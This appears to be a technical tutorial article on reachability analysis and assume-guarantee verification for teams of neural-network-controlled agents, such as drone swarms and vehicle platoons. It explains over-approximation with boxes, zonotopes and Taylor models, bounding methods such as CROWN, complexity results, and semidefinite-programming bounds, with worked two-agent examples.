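# Reachability analysis and assume-guarantee verification for teams of neural-network-controlled agents

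## What does it mean to verify a team of neural-network-controlled agents?

Reachability analysis checks a machine before it runs by computing every state it can reach and seeing whether any of them is dangerous. Control engineers have done this for decades with conventional controllers. The problem is harder when a neural network chooses the machine's actions, and harder again when several such machines share a road or airspace. Assume-guarantee verification divides the work by first proving that each machine meets its specification as long as the others meet theirs, and then proving that these results can be combined to cover the whole team.

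Work on teams is recent. Gates, Newton and Gatsis (2023) believed that their paper, *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, was the first to address reachability explicitly for several neural-network-controlled agents. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) still found, in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, that multi-agent policies were far less explored than single-agent ones.

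### A team and its closed loop

In *LEARN*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to fly 47-gram quadrotors through cluttered spaces. They ran a copy on each drone and flew six drones together, and 24 in simulation. Each drone measures its distance to obstacles with its own sensors and receives the positions and velocities of the two nearest drones by radio. The network computes the thrust of the drone's four rotors from these inputs and the drone's motion relative to its goal. The drones must reach their goals without touching each other.

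The network that maps what an agent observes to what it does is the agent's *policy*. The numbers that describe an agent at one moment form its *state*. For one of these drones there are 18, covering position, velocity, rate of rotation and orientation. The agents whose states enter agent $i$'s physics or its policy are its *neighbours*, $N_i$. Time runs in steps $k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, and at each step

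$$u^{i}_k = \pi_i\big(x^{i}_k,\, x^{N_i}_k\big), \qquad x^{i}_{k+1} = f_i\big(x^{i}_k,\, x^{N_i}_k,\, u^{i}_k,\, w^{i}_k\big).$$

The policy $\pi_i$ maps the agent's own state and its neighbours' states to an action $u^i$. The physics $f_i$ maps those states, the action and a disturbance $w^i$ to the agent's next state. The disturbance represents gusts and other effects that a designer cannot predict but can bound. Sensor error would enter the policy's inputs as a similar bounded disturbance. If we stack the states of all $M$ agents into one vector, the *joint state* $x_k$, and their disturbances into $w_k$, the separate equations combine into one, $x_{k+1} = F(x_k, w_k)$. This equation describes the *closed loop*, in which the policies choose actions from the current states and the physics uses those actions to produce the next states.

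Agents can affect one another through either equation. The flight equations of Chiu and colleagues contain no neighbour, so short of a collision their drones influence one another only through the policy. Gates and colleagues study linear systems in which both routes are open:

$$x^{i}_{k+1} = A_{ii}x^{i}_k + \sum_{j \in N_i} A_{ij}x^{j}_k + B_i u^{i}_k + w^{i}_k .$$

Here $w^i$ is an external input known in advance, and uncertainty enters later as a range of possible matrices. The main example is a platoon of vehicles. Each vehicle has three state variables (the error in its gap to the vehicle ahead, its speed, and its acceleration) and one neighbour, the vehicle ahead. The neighbour affects the vehicle through the physics, because the neighbour's speed changes the gap, and through the policy, because the network takes the neighbour's relative speed and acceleration as inputs.

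By the definitions of Gates and colleagues, control is *centralised* if each agent's action depends on the states of all agents, *distributed* if it depends on the states of some others, and *decentralised* if it depends only on the agent's own state. Usage varies. Chiu and colleagues call their scheme decentralised because no central computer steers the drones, but under these definitions a drone that takes in data from two neighbours is under distributed control.

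Most policies in this literature are ReLU networks. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear. It is a linear function as long as the same units stay active, and it bends only where a unit switches on or off.

*Parameter sharing* means that all agents run copies of one trained network, as the drones do. The copies still act differently because each receives different inputs.

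### Sets of states in place of single runs

A simulation follows one run from one starting point. Verification follows all runs at once. Let $X_0$ be the set of joint states in which the team may start, and $W$ the set of allowed disturbances. The *reachable set* $R_k$ contains every joint state that the loop can occupy at step $k$. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, define such sets by a recursion, which with the disturbance written out is

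$$R_0 = X_0, \qquad R_{k+1} = \{F(x,w) : x \in R_k,\ w \in W\}.$$

The *unsafe set* $U$ contains the joint states that the team must avoid. For the drones, it is $U = \{x : \lVert p^i - p^j \rVert < d \text{ for some } i \neq j\}$, where $p^i$ is the position of drone $i$ and $d$ is the smallest permitted distance. Because $U$ depends on distances between pairs of drones, one drone's state is not enough to determine whether the team is in it. The *horizon* $T$ is the number of steps, or seconds, that a guarantee covers. The team is safe over the horizon if $R_k$ and $U$ share no state for any $k$ from 0 to $T$. Horizons can be short, as in the platoon analysis by Gates and colleagues, which covers nine vehicles for five steps of 0.1 seconds each.

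Computing $R_k$ exactly is usually infeasible, so most tools compute an *over-approximation* $\bar R_k$, a set of simpler shape, such as a box, that contains $R_k$ and may be larger. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) illustrates how computing time affects the over-approximation, using two drones with conventional controllers. A region around each drone contains every position it could occupy over a short stretch of time ahead. With one millisecond of computing time, the regions are large and overlap. With fifty milliseconds and the same starting states, the computation can advance in smaller steps, and the regions shrink enough to leave a gap between them.

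Each drone is somewhere inside its region, so if there is a gap between the regions, the drones cannot meet, however loose the regions are. If the regions overlap, the drones still may not be able to meet, because the overlap may be at a spot that at least one of them cannot reach. In symbols, if $R_k \subseteq \bar R_k$ and $\bar R_k \cap U = \emptyset$, then $R_k \cap U = \emptyset$, but $\bar R_k \cap U \neq \emptyset$ does not determine whether $R_k \cap U$ is empty.

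A method is *sound* if it never declares an unsafe system safe, and over-approximation is the usual way to achieve this. A method is *complete* if, given enough time, it always determines whether the system is safe. A single over-approximation is not complete because it can overlap the unsafe set, which neither proves safety nor provides a counterexample.

Soundness is also always relative to a model. Phillips and colleagues predict motion with a first-order formula, position plus velocity times the length of the step. The computed region contains every position the formula allows, but a drone in the wind may be able to leave it.

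The analysis so far runs *forward*, from the initial states towards the unsafe set. *Backward* reachability starts at the unsafe set and finds the earlier states that lead into it. If none of these is an allowed initial state, the system is safe. For classical systems, a change of variables turns one computation into the other. Everett and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for systems with neural network controllers, because a network's layers generally can't be inverted to map a set backward.

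### One decision and a long run

Most tools for verifying neural networks examine a single evaluation of a single network. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls this *step-wise* verification. (Many of these policies are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and reward.) Step-wise verification checks whether any input in a specified region produces an output in a specified unsafe set. In the survey's example, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead, and the goal is to prove that the network does not pick "forward" for any sensor readings within a small error of that situation. *Multi-step* verification checks whether any run of the closed loop that starts in $X_0$ reaches $U$. Only one of the formal entries in the survey's comparison table is multi-step.

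A step-wise proof does not model the agent's physical dynamics, so it can show that the robot will turn, but not that it will turn early enough. It also does not establish which inputs the policy will receive, since those depend on where the policy's earlier actions have taken the agent. Small errors can therefore compound, and Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy that is robust at every step may still violate safety over a long run.

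Teams are also harder to verify because agents that are each proven correct can still collide. Suppose two drones fly toward each other head-on, and each has a policy that provably swerves whenever something is ahead. If one swerves to its own left and the other to its own right, both move to the same side and collide, even though both proofs are correct. According to the survey, it is an open question when checks on individual agents are enough to show that the team is safe.

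The clearest evidence of the gap comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers compressed an early version's large lookup table into 45 ReLU networks, each with six layers of 50 units, which advise the aircraft once a second whether to turn. The networks became a standard benchmark for step-wise verification. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analysed the networks and the aircraft's motion together as a closed loop, under assumptions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, instant and exact compliance with every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

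Bak and Tran worked backward from states in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart, and usually needed less than a minute to find an encounter that begins more than 60,000 feet apart and ends in a near-collision. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back into that path. Another lasted 159 seconds, with a new advisory every second. A few seconds before the end, the advice changed from weak left to strong right, just as the angle to the intruder wrapped around from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. They consider this jump in the angle a likely root cause. A step-wise check would cover the jump only if someone had already guessed that it mattered.

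### How hard the question is

Even the step-wise question is hard. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in earlier proofs and showed that, given linear constraints on a ReLU network's inputs and outputs, it is NP-complete to decide whether any permitted input produces an output that meets the constraints. No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem quickly in every case, although a proposed solution can be checked quickly.

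The proof shows where the difficulty sits. Fix for every ReLU whether it is active or not. The network is now linear, and a linear program finds a suitable input or rules one out in polynomial time. But $n$ units allow up to $2^n$ such patterns. For the converse, Sälzer and Lange build logic out of ReLUs. A small group of them computes

$$z = \max\big(0, \tfrac12 - x\big) + \max\big(0, x - \tfrac12\big) - \tfrac12,$$

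which is zero exactly when $x$ is 0 or 1. Requiring $z = 0$ therefore forces a continuous input to behave like a truth value, and other groups of units act as NOT, OR and AND. A fast verifier would then be a fast solver for 3SAT, the standard hard problem of satisfying a logical formula.

Verification is hard even for small networks. One layer is enough for hardness, and *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for networks four units wide with a single input between 0 and 1. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, extend the result to loops, in which a network four units wide receives its own output as its next input. They ask whether the network can reach a given region. The problem stays NP-complete if the step limit is no larger than the problem description. If the limit is written in binary, so that a few digits can specify a very long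 run, the problem is complete for NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. With no limit, it is undecidable.

These are worst cases, and a trained policy may not be one of them. Still, they force anyone building a verifier to choose between a complete method and an incomplete one. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that a complete verifier must split the problem into cases, exponentially many at worst, while an incomplete verifier runs in polynomial time by replacing the network with simpler bounds, but leaves some questions unanswered.

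The size of the team then multiplies everything. Six of the drones have a joint state of 108 numbers, and 24 have one of 432. A common way to tighten a loose over-approximation is to cut the starting set into smaller pieces. Halving the range of every number for six drones produces $2^{108}$ pieces, about $3 \times 10^{32}$. The activation patterns multiply as well. Each platoon network has 30 hidden units, so five vehicles have 150, and the ceiling on patterns rises from $2^{30}$ to $2^{150}$. Parameter sharing does not by itself lower that ceiling, since copies with different inputs can be in different patterns. Gates and colleagues timed an existing reachability method on the platoon, treated as one system:

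| Vehicles | Numbers in the joint state | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 seconds |
| 2 | 6 | 75 seconds |
| 3 | 9 | 563 seconds |
| 4 | 12 | 3,637 seconds |
| 5 | 15 | 41,025 seconds (over 11 hours) |

Five times as many vehicles took about ten thousand times as long, with networks that are tiny by current standards.

### Proved, probabilistic, observed

The word "guarantee" has several very different meanings in this literature. A *proved* guarantee holds for every allowed start and every allowed disturbance up to the horizon, provided the model is right. Bak and Tran obtained one for ACAS Xu in restricted conditions, proving that no near-collision occurs if the protected aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. It applies to a version of the system that rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the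 networks run, and it checks for collisions only once a second. Their procedure is complete in a qualified sense. As the grid becomes finer, the procedure either proves the rounded system safe or finds a real failure of the original, but proving the rounded system safe does not prove the original safe.

A *probabilistic* guarantee bounds the chance of a violation, for runs drawn from a stated distribution, and often holds only with a stated confidence. If 1.5 million independent random runs all end safely, for instance, then with 95% confidence the chance of failure per run is below about two in a million. That can be true of a system with known collisions. Bak and Tran simulated a hundred batches of 1.5 million random encounters in which the aircraft begin at different heights, and found on average 0.07 unsafe runs per batch. At least 93 of the hundred batches must have contained no failure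 at all, and any one of those would have supported the bound. (With both aircraft at the same height the average was 17.07.)

*Observed in tests* means that somebody ran the system and counted the outcomes. The tests can be much more sophisticated than random trials. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) covers algorithms that use optimisation, path planning and reinforcement learning to search for failures, or for the most likely failure. A failure found this way proves that the system can fail, but failures may still exist when a search finds none.

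The drones' safety was observed rather than proved. Chiu and colleagues used a mathematical safety filter to shape the rewards during training, but no filter corrects the actions in flight. In simulated straight-line flights, 97.5% of the drones reached their goals without a collision, and all drones did so in 88% of the runs. When the drones had to swap goals, 84.3% of them succeeded, and all succeeded in 48% of the runs. A proof about the joint state would apply to whole runs, so the comparable figures are 88% and 48%.

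## How are reachable sets computed, and why do they grow with the time horizon?

A verifier builds its over-approximation one step at a time. Given the set $\bar R_k$ for step $k$, it encloses all the actions that the policies can output for states in $\bar R_k$. Then it applies the physics to those states and actions, adds the disturbance, and encloses the result in a new set $\bar R_{k+1}$. This never drops a reachable state, so the method is sound. But $\bar R_k$ may also contain unreachable states, and the verifier includes their successors in $\bar R_{k+1}$ too.

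### One step for two agents on a line

Take two agents on a line that run the same policy: move half way towards the other agent if it is to the right, and otherwise stay put. In symbols,

$$x_1^+ = x_1 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\qquad x_2^+ = x_2 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

Agent 1 starts in $[0,1]$ and agent 2 in $[2,3]$. The difference $x_2-x_1$ is between 1 and 3, so agent 1's ReLU is always active and agent 2's is always inactive. Agent 1 moves to the midpoint and agent 2 does not move.

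The crudest calculation bounds the action separately from the position. Agent 1 moves by an amount in $[0.5, 1.5]$, and adding this to its starting position in $[0,1]$ gives a new position in $[0.5, 2.5]$. The true range is $[1,2]$. To reach 2.5, agent 1 would have to start at 1 and move by 1.5, but it moves that far only if it starts at 0.

Everett and colleagues reject this shortcut because it applies both extreme actions at every state. They bound the policy by linear functions of its input, substitute those functions into the equations of motion, and only then look for the extreme next states. In the example the linear function is exact, so agent 1's new position is $x_1+\tfrac12(x_2-x_1)=\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2$, which has the correct range, $[1,2]$. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) achieves the same effect by treating policy and physics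 as one computation graph and bounding the graph's output.

### From one neuron to a network

The example is easy because neither ReLU switches. In general, the input $z$ of a ReLU lies in some interval $[l,u]$. If $l\ge 0$ the output is $z$, and if $u\le 0$ it is zero. The unit is *unstable* if $l<0<u$, and then no single linear function describes it. The usual remedy is to enclose the output $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ in a triangle:

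$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the bent curve. The error is largest at $z=0$, where it equals $-lu/(u-l)$. For $z\in[-1,1]$, the line allows an output of 0.5 at that point, while the real unit outputs 0. Halving both $l$ and $u$ halves the error.

CROWN, a widely used bounding method, keeps the upper line and one lower line $\alpha z$, where any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is sound. It starts at the network's output and works backward. To bound the output from above, it replaces each unit that has a positive coefficient by its upper line, and each unit that has a negative coefficient by its lower line. When it reaches the input, it has a pair of linear bounds:

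$$\underline A\,x+\underline b\;\le\;\pi(x)\;\le\;\overline A\,x+\overline b\qquad\text{for all } x\in\bar R_k .$$

A variant, $\alpha$-CROWN, tunes the slopes to tighten the result.

A tool can also represent both pieces of every ReLU exactly. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses hybrid zonotopes, sets whose description includes yes-or-no variables. This description grows with the total number of unstable units across all time steps. The method therefore uses triangles instead once the description passes a chosen limit, and it scores each unit by the area of its triangle, $-lu/2$.

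### Which sets to carry

The simplest enclosure is a box, one interval per coordinate. It records how far each number can range and nothing about how the numbers go together. A *zonotope* also records linear relations:

$$Z=\{\,c+G\beta \;:\; \beta_j\in[-1,1]\,\}.$$

Here $c$ is the centre, and each column of $G$, a *generator*, says how the whole state shifts as one factor $\beta_j$ varies. Since all coordinates share the factors, the set can be slanted. A linear map $x\mapsto Wx+b$ turns it into the zonotope with centre $Wc+b$ and generators $WG$, with no error at all. An unstable ReLU needs a new factor:

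$$y=\lambda z+\mu+\mu\,\beta_{\text{new}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{u}{u-l},\qquad \mu=\frac{-lu}{2(u-l)}.$$

The list of generators therefore grows with every unstable unit. Tools limit its length by merging the small generators into a box, which loses the relations those generators encoded.

*Polynomial zonotopes* allow products and powers of the shared factors, so they can bend:

$$\Big\{\,c+\sum_i\Big(\prod_l \beta_l^{E_{li}}\Big)g_i+\sum_j\gamma_j h_j \;:\; \beta_l,\gamma_j\in[-1,1]\Big\}.$$

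The $E_{li}$ are whole-number exponents, the $g_i$ and $h_j$ are generators, and the $\gamma_j$ are independent factors, each used in only one term. A *Taylor model*, $p(x_0)+I$, is a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval that bounds the error.

Curved sets matter most for smooth policies, where the choice of polynomial also matters. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, point out that a Taylor expansion is accurate near one point, whereas reachability needs accuracy across a whole set. They enclosed the function $1/(1+25x^2)$ on $[-1,1]$ with polynomials of degree 10. The Taylor enclosure was about 30 million times too wide, and a higher degree made it worse. A Chebyshev polynomial fitted to the whole interval gave an enclosure 1.3 times the true width. Switching from Taylor to Chebyshev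 polynomials made no difference on a ReLU controller.

The time needed to enclose a neural network's outputs varies widely by method. For a network with $\kappa$ layers of at most $n$ units, *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) gives the time for one ordinary evaluation as proportional to $n^2\kappa$, compared with $n^2q\kappa$ for a zonotope with $q$ generators and $n^3\kappa^2$ for CROWN. On an eight-layer network with a single input, the zonotope was 1.44 times as wide as the range found by sampling. CROWN's enclosure was 1.26 times as wide and took 54 milliseconds, while $\alpha$-CROWN's was only 0.2% wider than the sampled range but took 4.3 seconds.

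Plain intervals did well in the same test, at 1.05 times the sampled range, because the network was a difference of two monotone networks, an architecture that suits intervals. That result does not carry over to ordinary networks. When Xie and Alanwar tested a six-layer digit classifier under changes of brightness and contrast, interval arithmetic certified none of 60 images for any positive amount of change.

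Zonotope enclosures can become much looser as the number of inputs grows, which matters for teams because their joint states have many dimensions. When Fingerhut and colleagues raised the number of inputs from 2 to 100 without making the target function more nonlinear, the zonotope enclosure grew from 1.65 to 360 times the sampled range.

### A false collision alarm

Suppose the two agents on the line must stay at least 0.2 apart. At each step agent 1 moves to the midpoint between them, so the gap $x_2-x_1$ halves. The gap starts in $[1,3]$ and is in $[0.25,0.75]$ after two steps, so the agents are safe. Agent 1 is then at $\tfrac14x_1+\tfrac34x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the starting positions. This position ranges over $[1.5,2.5]$, and agent 2 is still in $[2,3]$.

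| Step | Range of agent 1 | Range of agent 2 | True gap | Gap according to the separate ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 1] | [2, 3] | [1, 3] | [1, 3] |
| 1 | [1, 2] | [2, 3] | [0.5, 1.5] | [0, 2] |
| 2 | [1.5, 2.5] | [2, 3] | [0.25, 0.75] | [−0.5, 1.5] |

The separate ranges overlap between 2 and 2.5, so a tool that compares them reports a possible collision. This false alarm comes from pairing states that never occur together. Agent 1 can be at 2.5 only if agent 2 is at 3, and agent 2 can be at 2 only if agent 1 is at 1.75 or less. Both ReLUs are always stable, so there is no relaxation error and each range is exact. Tighter bounds on the network would therefore not help.

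A zonotope keeps these pairings. Write the starting positions as $x_1=0.5+0.5\beta_1$ and $x_2=2.5+0.5\beta_2$. After two steps,

$$x_1=2+0.125\beta_1+0.375\beta_2,\qquad x_2=2.5+0.5\beta_2,$$

$$x_2-x_1=0.5-0.125\beta_1+0.125\beta_2\in[0.25,\,0.75].$$

Most of agent 1's uncertainty comes from uncertainty about agent 2, because agent 1 has been following agent 2. When we subtract one position from the other, this shared uncertainty largely cancels. It can't cancel if we bound each position with a separate box, because the boxes don't record how the two positions are related.

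Computing a separate range for each coordinate causes more trouble for teams than for single agents. Separate ranges may be good enough to check a speed limit or a wall, which constrains only one agent's coordinates. But a rule about the distance between agents concerns the difference between their positions, and the policies are designed to make those positions depend on each other, which separate ranges don't capture.

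### How the errors compound

Relaxation error and lost dependence make each other worse, as a third step of the example shows. The boxes $[1.5,2.5]$ and $[2,3]$ imply that $x_2-x_1$ lies in $[-0.5,1.5]$. Agent 1's ReLU is active in every real run, but over this interval it appears unstable and needs a triangle relaxation. The triangle's upper line puts agent 1's upper bound at 2.875, above the true limit of 2.75. Agent 2 never moves, but its ReLU also appears unstable, so its computed range extends to 3.125. From this step on, even each agent's individual range is too wide, and wider ranges make more units appear unstable.

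Reachability analysis can lose the dependence between state variables even without a neural network. If a square is rotated by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is $\sqrt2$ times as wide as the square. Rotating that box and enclosing it in a new upright box increases the width by the same factor again. After eight rotations, the original square would be back where it started, but the box would be 16 times as wide. This is called the *wrapping effect*. Manganaris and colleagues say it is why errors often compounded rapidly when tools alternated between analysing the network and analysing the physics.

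Xie and Alanwar measured such a collapse on TORA, a standard benchmark in which a neural network controls a cart. They started from a set 82 times as wide as the published one and compared Taylor with Chebyshev enclosures. The two differed by at most 10% up to step 5. The Taylor set was 1.7 times as wide as the Chebyshev set at step 7 and 3.6 times as wide at step 9. At step 10 it passed the limit beyond which they count a run as lost. The Chebyshev set stayed within that limit for all ten steps but ended eight times as wide as the true set.

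Reachable sets do not always blow up over a longer horizon, because a good controller pulls nearby states together, which can shrink the error faster than each step adds to it. When Xie and Alanwar started TORA from a set 40 times the published width, every polynomial enclosure they tested lasted more than 640 steps. At 52 times the published width, the Taylor enclosure failed after 32 steps and the Chebyshev enclosure after 40. In other runs, the true states converged to a point but both enclosures blew up because of the box that carried the set from one step to the next.

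### Carrying the dependence across steps

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) distinguish tools that enclose only the range of the state from tools that enclose the state as a function of the initial state. Their tool, POLAR-Express, is of the second kind. It passes a Taylor model $p(x_0)+I$ through the policy layer by layer, then through the differential equations of the physics. The next control step starts from the resulting polynomial, which is still in terms of $x_0$. The polynomials therefore preserve the relationship between coordinates that depend on the same part of the initial state. For an unstable ReLU, the tool uses a Bernstein polynomial, a smooth curve that lies above the bend. At degree 1, this gives the same band as the zonotope formula above. A higher degree gives a tighter bound. For example, on $[-0.5,1.5]$, the greatest error falls from 0.375 at degree 1 to 0.281 at degree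 2.

Wrapping can still enlarge the interval $I$, since each layer multiplies it by a matrix and the plain method normally boxes the result. POLAR-Express stores the interval and the matrices separately, multiplies the matrices together, and draws one box at the end. This takes time quadratic in the number of layers, while the plain method takes linear time. Another technique, *shrink wrapping*, occasionally absorbs the interval back into the polynomial. According to *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026), existing versions add a lot of error when the state has many dimensions, which is a problem for joint states.

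Wang and colleagues tested whether tight network bounds are enough on their own by combining $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, which computes such bounds, with Flow\*, an established tool for differential equations, and passing only intervals between them. On a cruise-control problem with six state variables and 50 control steps, the combination ran for half an hour and gave an inconclusive result. POLAR-Express proved the property in under three seconds. On a quadrotor with twelve state variables, POLAR-Express took about nine minutes, while the combination failed after three control steps. In the same test, the sets that another tool, CORA, computed for the quadrotor did not contain the simulated flights, so a proof that a method is sound does not guarantee that its implementation is correct.

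Linear bounds can also preserve dependence if the tool *unrolls* the loop, chaining copies of the policy and the physics, one for each step, into a single graph. CLIPPER, presented in *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), bounds the state at step $k$ by linear functions of the initial state and all the disturbances so far. In the two-agent example, this gives the exact gap.

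CROWN's running time grows with the square of the number of layers, so bounding an unrolled graph of $T$ steps can take $T^2$ times as long as bounding one step if the tool uses CROWN for every unit. CLIPPER avoids most of this extra time by computing ordinary boxes first and using them to set the interval $[l,u]$ for each unit. The linear bounds then restore the dependence, but the triangles are still as large as the boxes made them. By default CLIPPER uses boxes alone and unrolls only for the steps where the check fails.

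CLIPPER solved 10 of 12 standard benchmark problems, more than any of the five tools it was compared with. It still outputs its sets as boxes, and Akinwande and colleagues think this is why CORA, which uses zonotopes, did better on vehicles that turn. For one such vehicle, CORA took 13 seconds and CLIPPER took 79. All of these proofs apply to a discrete-time model of the physics, whereas POLAR-Express also covers the times between steps.

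### Splitting and refinement

Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces tightens a loose enclosure because more ReLUs become stable and the triangle relaxations of the others shrink. It also less directly reduces the error from losing track of how variables depend on each other, because ignoring that dependence adds little error when each variable has a narrow range.

The example shows how much computation splitting can take. Suppose the tool tracks only separate ranges, and we cut agent 2's starting interval into equal pieces. With two or three pieces, some of the ranges still touch. Four pieces rule out contact, but proving that the agents stay 0.2 apart takes fifteen, whereas one zonotope proved it in a single run. Cutting agent 1's interval as well would not reduce the fifteen, because the piece that contains agent 1's rightmost start, 1, needs agent 2's interval cut just as finely.

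With many agents, whether splitting is practical depends on which coordinates are cut. Halving all $n$ coordinates multiplies the number of pieces by $2^n$ in every round. Xie and Alanwar cut only the widest coordinate each time. On a system with two state variables, the Taylor method then needed 1.4 to 3 times as many runs as the Chebyshev method to cover the same starting set. They expect the amount of computation to approach the $2^n$ pattern when several directions need splitting at once. Splitting can still work well when each enclosure is quick to compute. Everett and colleagues used fast linear bounds on many pieces and got sets with a fifth of the excess of an earlier method based on semidefinite programming, in 1/150 of the time.

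CLIPPER can also split later in the run. It can split the set of states at step 15, for example, if the dynamics are most nonlinear there, or split on an unstable ReLU by treating it as active in one piece and inactive in the other. It then has to recompute the boxes for the remaining steps separately for each piece. With a budget of 96 pieces, allowing splits at any step gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than splitting only the starting set, and took 15 to 25% longer.

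One can also train the policy so that a method needing little computation is enough. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) used CROWN to compute reachable sets at every round of training and penalised their volume. Two policies for a simple vehicle, one trained with a strong penalty and the other with a weak one, drove almost identically in sampled runs, but the computed sets were much tighter for the policy with the strong penalty. So the looseness of a computed set can depend on the weights that training produced, even when the behaviour is nearly the same. This approach doesn't help when the policy is already trained and can't be changed.

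### Working from both ends

Forward reachable sets are loosest at late steps, so it can help to replace those steps with a few steps backward from the unsafe set. FaBRIC, which Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) describe in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, runs forward for most of the horizon and backward for the rest. For the backward steps, it writes one forward step as a set of constraints and uses an optimiser to search for states whose successors can land in the target, so it does not need to invert the network. Because of disturbances, the same state may or may not lead to the unsafe set, so the backward set must include every state that *may* lead there. If the forward sets avoid the unsafe set and the last of them also misses all the backward sets, the system is safe for the whole horizon.

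Each backward step involves a search that includes a forward step, so it takes longer than a forward step alone, but using a few can reduce the total time. On a car model with a horizon of 50 steps, 47 forward and 3 backward steps took 292 seconds with the smallest of three networks, while 50 forward steps took 1,303. With the largest network, the times were 409 and 2,928 seconds. On the easier TORA benchmark, backward steps only added time, raising the total from 2 to 6.4 seconds with the smallest network.

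For the two agents on the line, working backward is easy by hand. Whichever agent is on the left moves to the midpoint, so the distance halves at each step, and agents that are less than 0.2 apart after two steps must have started less than 0.8 apart. The allowed starts are at least 1 apart, so none of them can lead to a distance below 0.2 after two steps. This argument doesn't need ranges for the separate positions. But the set of states with a distance below 0.8 is a diagonal strip in the plane of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and FaBRIC encloses its backward sets in boxes. A box around the part of the strip where both positions lie between 0 and 3 contains all the allowed starts, so it would produce the same false alarm again.

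## Can a team be analysed one agent at a time?

A box around a joint state is a list of ranges, one for each state variable, and a verifier can compute each range separately. Gates and colleagues use this to split one large problem for the team into a small problem for each agent. To find where an agent can be at the next step, their method uses only the current ranges of that agent and its neighbours.

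They started from a method for single systems that Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Reach-SDP*. Hu and colleagues had tested it for six steps on a system with two state variables, and for ten steps, or one second of flight, on a quadrotor model with six state variables and a network of 64 hidden units.

### From one box to the next

In the model of Gates and colleagues, an agent has a separate small network for each neighbour. Each network takes in the agent's state and that neighbour's state. The agent adds the outputs and clips the sum to its actuator limits.

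The method first merges these networks into one. It copies the agent's own state to each of them, places them side by side without cross-connections, and adds their outputs in the last layer. Two extra ReLU layers do the clipping. The merged network computes exactly the same action, so the merge adds no error.

Next, the method stacks the agent's box and its neighbours' boxes into one input box. For each state variable, it solves two optimisation problems to find the tightest upper and lower limits it can prove, and these limits define the agent's new box. Once every agent has a new box, those boxes become the inputs for the next step. Within a step, no agent's calculation depends on another's result, so they can all run in parallel.

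### How quadratic constraints prove a limit

An agent with one ReLU shows how the optimisation works. Its state $x$ lies in $[-1,1]$, and its next state is $x^+=y-\tfrac12x$, where $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. This equals $|x|/2$, so its true maximum is $\tfrac12$, but bounding $y$ and $-\tfrac12x$ separately gives an upper bound of $\tfrac32$.

The method describes the range and the ReLU by constraints that are at most quadratic:

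$$1-x^2\ge 0,\qquad y(x-y)=0,\qquad y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge x.$$

The equation forces $y$ to be either 0 or $x$, and the last two inequalities select the larger of these. To prove that $x^+\le\tfrac12$, take the difference $x^+-\tfrac12$ and add the first two constraints with weights $\tfrac14$ and 1:

$$\big(y-\tfrac12x-\tfrac12\big)+\tfrac14\big(1-x^2\big)+y(x-y)=-\big(y-\tfrac12x-\tfrac12\big)^2 .$$

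The right-hand side is never positive. On the left, the second term is never negative for an allowed $x$ and the third is zero, so the first bracket can't be positive. This proves the upper limit. Adding half of $y-x\ge0$ to half of $y\ge0$ gives $y-\tfrac12x\ge0$, which proves the lower limit. Both limits are exact here.

A solver has to find the weights and the limit $h$. The left-hand side is a quadratic expression in $x$ and $y$, which we can write as $v^\top M v$ with $v=(x,y,1)$. It is never positive if the matrix $M$ is *negative semidefinite*, written $M\preceq0$. The entries of $M$ depend linearly on the weights and $h$, so minimising $h$ subject to $M\preceq0$ is a *semidefinite program*, a kind of convex optimisation problem for which good solvers exist.

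For a real agent, $v$ contains its own state, its neighbours' states and the output of every ReLU in the merged network. There is also a constraint for each pair of ReLUs, $(y_j-y_i)^2\le(y_j-y_i)(x_j-x_i)$, because a ReLU's output never falls as its input rises and never rises faster than its input. The program for one face is then

$$\text{minimise } h\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta+\Theta+\Psi(h)\preceq 0,$$

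where $\Delta$ collects the weighted constraints on the input box, $\Theta$ those on the network, and $\Psi(h)$ the proposed limit on the agent's next state.

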